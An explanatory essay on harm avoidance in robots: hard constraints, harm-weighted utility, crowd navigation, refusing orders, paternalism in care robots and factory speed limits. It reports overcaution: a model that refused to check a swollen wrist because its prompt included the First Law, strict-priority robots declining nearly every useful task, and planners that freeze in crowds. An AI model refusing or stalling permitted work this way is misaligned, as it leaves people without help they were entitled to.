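In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) designed a planner with hard constraints. They wanted to prevent cases such as a construction robot filling a pothole as ordered but leaving its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

The planner accepts two types of condition. The robot must never make a *dont-disturb* condition false, even if someone orders it to. It may make a *restore* condition false while it works, for example by opening a drawer, but should make it true again by the end. Orders override restore conditions, so the robot leaves the drawer open if that is the only way to do what it was told.

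Formally, a plan of $n$ actions respects the condition "don't disturb $C$" if

$$W_0\models C\;\Rightarrow\;W_j\models C\quad\text{for every }j=1,\dots,n$$

Here $W_0$ is the state of the world when the robot gets its order, $W_j$ is the state after its $j$th action, and $\models$ means that $C$ is true in that state. If $C$ is already false at the start, the robot doesn't have to make it true. This keeps the conditions from contradicting each other, because a robot that does nothing satisfies all of them.

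Suppose the condition is that the corridor floor is dry or has a warning sign on it, and someone orders the robot to clean the corridor. Before the planner adds mopping to the plan, it checks whether this could break the condition. If so, it has four options:

- **Disavow:** if the floor was already wet, mopping causes no new violation, and the robot goes ahead.
- **Confront:** if only a soaked mop leaves the floor wet, the robot wrings it out first.
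- **Evade:** the robot puts up a sign, so the condition stays true.
- **Refuse:** the robot drops the mopping and looks for another method, such as vacuuming. If there is none, it turns down the order.

This procedure is sensible because the robot looks for a safe way to obey before refusing. Its weak point is the option to disavow. If the floor is already wet from a leak, the robot may add more water without putting up a sign, because a condition that is either true or false can't represent a floor getting more slippery.

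The planner also assumes that the robot knows everything relevant about its surroundings, that nothing changes unless the robot changes it, and that every action has a predictable result. These assumptions are reasonable for a program that tidies computer files, but none of them holds in a kitchen with a toddler.

For robots that move among people, engineers often enforce a hard constraint with a *control barrier function*. This is a number that is positive while the robot is safe and falls to zero at the edge of safety. Suppose a robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from people, and let $s$ be its distance from the nearest person minus 0.5 m. The controller lets $s$ shrink only in proportion to how much of it is left:

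$$\frac{ds}{dt}\ge-\alpha s$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the robot may approach a standing woman at up to 2 m/s when it is 2.5 m away, at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away, and not at all at 0.5 m. Many times a second, the controller checks the planned motion against this limit. If the motion would exceed it, the controller substitutes the most similar motion that complies. The planner can then make mistakes without bringing the robot too close, as long as the sensors measure the distance correctly and the brakes are strong enough.

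If the woman is 1 m away and walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.5 m/s or more. If there is a wall behind it, no available motion satisfies the constraint. A robot sharing a lift with four people would be in that position for the whole ride. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what the robot does when it can't comply.

### Strict priority and the idle robot

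Suppose a robot helps a man practise walking after a stroke. Plan A takes him up a flight of stairs, and plan B takes him along a level corridor. On a scale chosen by his physiotherapist, plan A has an expected benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 2, while plan B has a benefit of 7 and no harm. A robot that gives strict priority to avoiding harm would choose plan B, even if plan A had an expected benefit of 1,000.

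But no walk is completely safe. If the corridor has an expected harm of 0.001, the least harmful plan is to leave the man in his chair, which brings no benefit and no harm. Under strict priority, the robot gives up 7 points of benefit to avoid 0.001 points of harm. It would refuse nearly any useful task for the same reason, since nearly all of them carry some risk.

This argument assumes that harm is measured against what would happen if the robot did nothing. If a nurse would otherwise have walked him along the corridor, leaving him in the chair makes him about 7 points worse off than he would be under usual care, and strict priority requires the robot to get him moving. A hospital could therefore use strict priority without preventing its robots from acting, but only if it specified usual care in detail for every task.

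### Harm as a weight

Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm from the utility of the outcome:

$$V=U-\lambda h$$

Here $U$ is the utility for the person affected, $h$ is the counterfactual harm, and $\lambda$ is the agent's *harm aversion*. The gain in expected utility over the baseline is expected benefit minus expected harm, so a plan with benefit $b$ scores $b-(1+\lambda)h$. The agent accepts one unit of harm only if it brings more than $1+\lambda$ units of benefit.

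In the original version of the walking example, the stairs score $10-2(1+\lambda)=8-2\lambda$ and the corridor scores 7. If $\lambda$ is 0, harm and benefit count equally and the stairs score higher, 8 to 7. The plans tie when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and above that the corridor scores higher.

With the corridor's harm set at 0.001, the three approaches give these results:

| Rule | Stairs | Corridor | Chair | The robot's choice |
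|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint: expected harm of at most 1 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Corridor |
| Strict priority | Harm 2 | Harm 0.001 | Harm 0 | Chair |
| Weight, λ = 0.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 0 | Stairs |
| Weight, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 0 | Corridor |
| Weight, λ = 10,000 | −19,992 | −3.0 | 0 | Chair |

A very large weight on harm has the same effect here as strict priority for avoiding it. But with any weight above zero, the robot never picks a more harmful plan when a less harmful one is at least as good for the person overall.

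Richens and colleagues tested harm aversion on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Harm meant that a patient's symptoms improved less than they would have without the drug, so side effects did not count. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with no harm aversion and 17.3 mg with a harm aversion $\lambda$ of 100. Near the best dose, a small gain in improvement adds a lot of harm, so lowering the dose could remove half of the expected harm while reducing the drug's effect by 0.2%, or 90% of the harm while reducing the effect by 2%.

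Robots can probably make similar trade-offs, giving up a little speed to reduce the harm a collision could cause. A moving arm's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so an arm that moves 10% more slowly carries 19% less energy and takes only about 11% longer to make the same movement.

One objection to weights is that a large enough benefit can justify any harm. With a $\lambda$ of 10, a harm of 2 is acceptable for any benefit above 22, even if the benefit consists of many small conveniences and the harm is a broken hip. Scheutz cites the dictum that "rights trump utility" and gives the right to life as an example. He also doubts that a robot could obtain suitable numbers for every cost and benefit in time to act.

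Constraints need less information and computation than a utility function. Weld and Etzioni chose them partly because a robot with constraints can stop at the first acceptable plan, while a robot with a utility function has to look for the best one, which in the worst case means examining every plan. Most robots should probably have a hard constraint against severe injuries and weigh bumps, delays and discomfort against their other goals.

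### The robot that freezes in a crowd

A hard constraint against collisions can lead to the freezing robot problem, in which the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the problem in a 2010 paper (abstract reproduced in fish60, *Lab Meeting November 15, 2010 (fish60)*, 2010).

Trautman and Krause showed that the planner froze because it treated people as if they would keep walking whatever the robot did. People in a real crowd make room for each other, and in a busy corridor a gap often opens only after someone starts to move towards it. Neither the predictions of where each person would go nor the uncertainty in them had much to do with the problem, so improving them would do little to fix it.

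Stopping is sometimes the right choice. *Look Further* (2026) describes a study in which people rated a robot that stopped for them as the most polite and the most trusted, and one that passed quickly as the worst. That is a good reason to stop for one person in a quiet corridor, but during a shift change a stationary robot is one more obstacle. The paper's own system starts making room when a person is still 8 m away, which may avoid the choice between stopping and squeezing past.

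An earlier remedy is to avoid places where the robot would get stuck. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will walk, marks the zone where the robot could freeze or get in people's way, and steers the robot around it.

Robots that learn by trial and error can learn to freeze. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) point out in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* that a large penalty for collisions can encourage freezing, since a robot that stays put rarely drives into anyone. They added a smaller penalty for coming close to people and reduced this penalty as the crowd around the robot grew. They trained the robot in a simulated 3 by 3 m square with 11 to 16 pedestrians, then tested it with up to 21.

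At the highest density, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 86.4% of runs and spent less than 1% of its time frozen. When the penalty for closeness did not change with crowd density, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 80.4% of runs, although this rate varied a lot between batches. So giving less weight to each person's space seems to have made the robot safer as well as faster. But in about one run in eight, it reached its goal after hitting someone, a rate no hospital would accept with real patients.

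Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiCrowd*, have the robot follow people who are going its way. A learned policy picks a point near a suitable group, and a short-range planner steers towards it while keeping clear of everyone. They compared this with the same planner heading straight for the goal. In simulations with recorded pedestrians, who could not react to the robot, the results were:

| | Follows the crowd | Heads straight for the goal |
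|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal without a collision | 88% | 76% |
| Collides | 12% | 9% |
| Runs out of time | 0% | 15% |
| Average travel time | 21.8 s | 40.7 s |
| Share of time frozen | 0.1% | 5.6% |

Strict priority favours the direct planner, because it collides less often. With a weight, the answer depends on how bad a collision is. If a completed trip is worth 1, running out of time is worth 0 and a collision costs $c$, the crowd-follower scores $0.88-0.12c$ and the direct planner $0.76-0.09c$. The crowd-follower is better as long as a collision is less than four times as bad as a completed trip is good. That is plausible if the robot brushes someone's coat, but not if it knocks over an old man. (The simulation counted any approach within half a metre as a collision, so some of these may have been near misses.)

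When the simulated pedestrians could react, neither planner hit anyone, and the crowd-follower was still about nine seconds faster. Zhu and colleagues also ran 20 trials in a crowded science museum and saw no collisions or freezing. But the robot moved by itself only while a human supervisor held its handle, and visitors may give more room to a robot with a person beside it.

### Orders a robot should refuse

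Asimov ranked preventing harm above obedience, and Weld and Etzioni gave their dont-disturb conditions the same priority over orders. But a robot that can refuse orders needs a way to decide when to refuse and a way to explain its refusals.

In 2015 Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz described a robot that checks an order against five conditions before accepting it. The robot has to know how to do what the person asks, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. The person must also be entitled to give the order, and the action must not break any rule the robot follows. In a demonstration, a small humanoid on a table refused to walk forward because it had detected the edge. After the man giving the order promised to catch it, the robot walked off the edge into his hands.

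The danger in that case was to the robot, but the same exchange would also be useful when people are at risk. Suppose a man tells a kitchen robot to pour boiling water into a glass jug. If the robot explains that the glass might crack, he can tell it that the jug is heatproof. If it refused without explaining why, the task would go undone and he would be annoyed.

The robot in the demonstration took the man at his word. This trust is also a risk, because someone who wanted a robot to hurt another person could make a false promise. It seems reasonable for a robot to accept reassurance from the person who would be at risk, but to be much more sceptical of reassurance from anyone else. For example, if a visitor tells a robot to lift a patient and says the patient doesn't mind, the robot should ask the patient.

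A robot should clearly refuse an order when obeying would injure someone who has not agreed to the risk and there is no safer way to comply. If the robot is unsure, it should ask a question first. Robots can also refuse too readily. One model refused to check a swollen wrist for a fracture because its prompt included the First Law.

Sometimes a robot can obey an order only by leaving someone in pain. Scheutz describes a care robot under orders to consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. Its patient wakes up in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows that the drug would be harmless, but it can't reach anyone because the wireless connection is down. It must either break its orders or let the patient suffer for no medical reason.

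The patient stays in pain if the robot treats the order as a hard constraint, but gets the drug if the robot always puts avoiding harm first and his continued pain counts as a harm. Scheutz expects that a human carer's choice would depend on how severe the pain was, how much empathy she felt, and whether she could later justify breaking the rule to the supervisor.

In Scheutz's story, the robot knows that the drug is safe. A real robot might be wrong, for instance because the patient's daughter gave him a tablet an hour earlier. This is a good reason for the order, so the robot should not be free to ignore it whenever it is confident. It would be better to write an exception in advance, which could allow the drug if a supervisor has approved it or if the dose is within a limit the patient's doctor has already signed. Weld and Etzioni's planner could then avoid the conflict. The hospital should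 also give the robot a second way to call for help.

### The patient who won't take her pills

Preventing harm to a person can also conflict with respecting her freedom. Overriding someone's choice for her own good is called *paternalism*. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, programmed a small Nao robot to remind patients to take their medicine and to email a supervisor if they don't. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how the robot balances three duties: to let the patient benefit from the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect her autonomy. The robot fails to respect her autonomy if it nags her too often or reports her too soon.

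The Andersons used a learning program to derive a general principle for balancing these duties from cases in which people had agreed on the right decision. According to this principle, a care robot should challenge a patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare.

For each medicine, a supervisor, typically a doctor, enters five things:

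- when the dose is due;
- the greatest harm that could result from missing it;
- how long it would take for that harm to occur;
- the greatest benefit the patient could expect;
- how long it would take for that benefit to be lost.

The robot uses the doctor's entries to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating each duty, and recalculates as time passes. In related work, the Andersons scored duties from −2, a serious violation, to +2, the highest degree of satisfaction. Suppose that missing a heart pill causes a violation that grows steadily from 0 to −2 over eight hours, and that the robot steps in at −1. It would leave the patient alone for four hours. If the doctor had entered four hours instead of eight, the robot would step in after two. If the pill were a vitamin that did a little good, and skipping it did no harm, the robot would accept her refusal.

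The learned rule allows the robot to challenge the patient over a loss of benefit only if the loss is severe, but it sets no minimum severity for harm. Taken literally, this means that preventing even slight harm always takes priority over her freedom. This does little damage when the robot can only speak and send emails, although a patient may not want her doctor to hear about every missed pill. The same rule would be alarming in a robot strong enough to block a doorway.

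Hutler and colleagues worry that a robot trained on dilemmas written for human adults will learn principles that suit humans but not robots. For example, they would rather not let a robot judge whether a patient's decision is fully autonomous.

The reminder robot avoids this problem by assuming that its patient is a competent adult. But an infection can leave a lucid patient badly confused within two days. Hutler and colleagues' doubt seems justified as long as robots are poor at judging such changes, but a robot could still report them. For example, it could tell a nurse that the patient has asked four times what day it is, and let the nurse decide what that means.

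A competent adult may also understand a risk and decide to take it. Suppose a woman of 84 likes to walk to the end of her garden every morning without her walking frame, and has a one in 1,000 chance of falling each time. Over a year, her chance of at least one fall is about 31%. A robot designed to minimise falls would keep her indoors. She may think that a year of mornings in the garden is worth the risk, and it is hard to see why the robot's judgement should replace hers.

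In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale her investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. If the assistant is sufficiently averse to *risk*, it shrinks or cancels her investment and never makes the trade. If it is averse to *harm*, measured against leaving her investment alone, it never reduces her expected return.

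Similarly, a robot that penalised every fall would have a reason to lock the garden door. If it penalised only the harm it caused, compared with leaving the woman alone, it would have a reason to offer her its arm instead, and locking the door would count as harm. This works only if the baseline is leaving her alone. A care home that uses the robot to prevent falls might choose a different baseline, which it would then have to justify to her.

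Weld and Etzioni considered a "vigilant" agent that prevents people from harming themselves, such as a computer that asks whether you really want to delete all your files. They guessed that users would find such an agent extremely annoying. People would probably welcome a warning about an unusual and serious risk, but they would not tolerate one before every walk in the garden.

The woman is free to put only herself at risk. If she leaves the gas on in a block of flats, the robot should turn it off whether or not she objects.

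### Slower robots and faster workers

In a factory, the cost of caution is easy to measure. Suppose an arm moves parts 1 m across a bench and returns, and needs 3 seconds per cycle to grip and release. Ignoring the time it takes to speed up and slow down, its output would be:

| Arm's speed | Reason for the speed | Parts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | The arm works behind a fence | 900 |
| 0.63 m/s | Limit for hitting a chest, from the existing standard | 583 |
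| 0.25 m/s | The same limit with the lower force that the Magdeburg team proposed | 327 |

An employer who loses a third or two thirds of the output has a strong incentive to argue for a looser limit. The employer can avoid most of this loss by slowing the arm only when someone is near. If workers are within reach 10% of the time, an arm that runs at 0.25 m/s near them and at 2 m/s otherwise would still move about 840 parts an hour. The employer then has to pay for sensors reliable enough to detect every worker.

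A fast robot can also injure people without touching them. If it delivers more work per hour, the people beside it may have to bend, lift and reach more often. The American news organisation Reveal reported in 2020 that the rate of serious injury between 2016 and 2019 was about 50% higher in Amazon's warehouses with robots than in its other warehouses. The robots saved workers a lot of walking by bringing shelves to them, but the company expected the workers to pick far more items an hour. Amazon disputed the conclusion and attributed its high figures to careful reporting of injuries.

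The comparison doesn't prove that pace caused the injuries, since the warehouses may have differed in other ways. Rania Gihleb and colleagues, however, found in 2022 that areas of the United States with more industrial robots had lower rates of workplace injury, probably because the robots took over dangerous tasks. Both findings could be true, because a welding robot replaces a worker in a hazardous job, while a warehouse robot may leave a worker with the repetitive part of her job and speed it up.

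A warehouse robot can obey every contact limit while a worker develops a bad back, which is a problem for a do-no-harm rule. The robot's sensors can't detect strain that builds up over months, and the company sets the quota. When workers rush, a safety feature can also become a hazard. In one of Scheutz's examples, a delivery robot stops suddenly to avoid a worker hurrying past, and she runs into it.

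### Who should set the weights

The designer, the user, the employer and the legislature all have some claim to decide how much weight a robot should give to avoiding harm. The designer decides first, because the robot needs settings before anyone switches it on. Designers know best how the robot fails, but they don't know how much a particular patient values her mornings in the garden. They also have a reason to favor speed over caution, since their company profits when the robot looks quick in demonstrations.

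The user is well placed to weigh risks to herself. The harm-penalised utility suits her case because she gets both the benefit and the harm. She could reasonably choose a low harm aversion for her own walking practice and take the stairs.

The choice is different when a plan benefits one person and harms another. Suppose plan A gains an employer 10 and harms a worker by 2, while plan B gains him 7 and does not harm her. If the employer set the robot's harm aversion at 0.2, it would choose A, and he would keep the gain while the worker got the sore shoulder. Employers should therefore be free to make a robot more cautious around their workers than the law requires, but not less.

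Hutler and colleagues would leave such trade-offs, like those over privacy, to democratic institutions. They compare these decisions to public health policy, where a range of choices is defensible. As a first step, they suggest research into what the people affected need and value. They also want nurses and surgical assistants to help design the robots that will do similar work.

This seems right for risks to bystanders, who choose neither the robot nor its settings. But a legislature can't set a number for every movement of every robot, and would take years to correct a bad one. It could set limits on severe injury, forbid employers to trade workers' safety for output, and require manufacturers to publish the default weights. Within those limits, the user could adjust the weights for risks to herself, preferably through choices that are easier to understand than $\lambda$. A walking-aid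 robot might ask her whether she would rather practise on the stairs or in the corridor, and tell her how often people fall on each.
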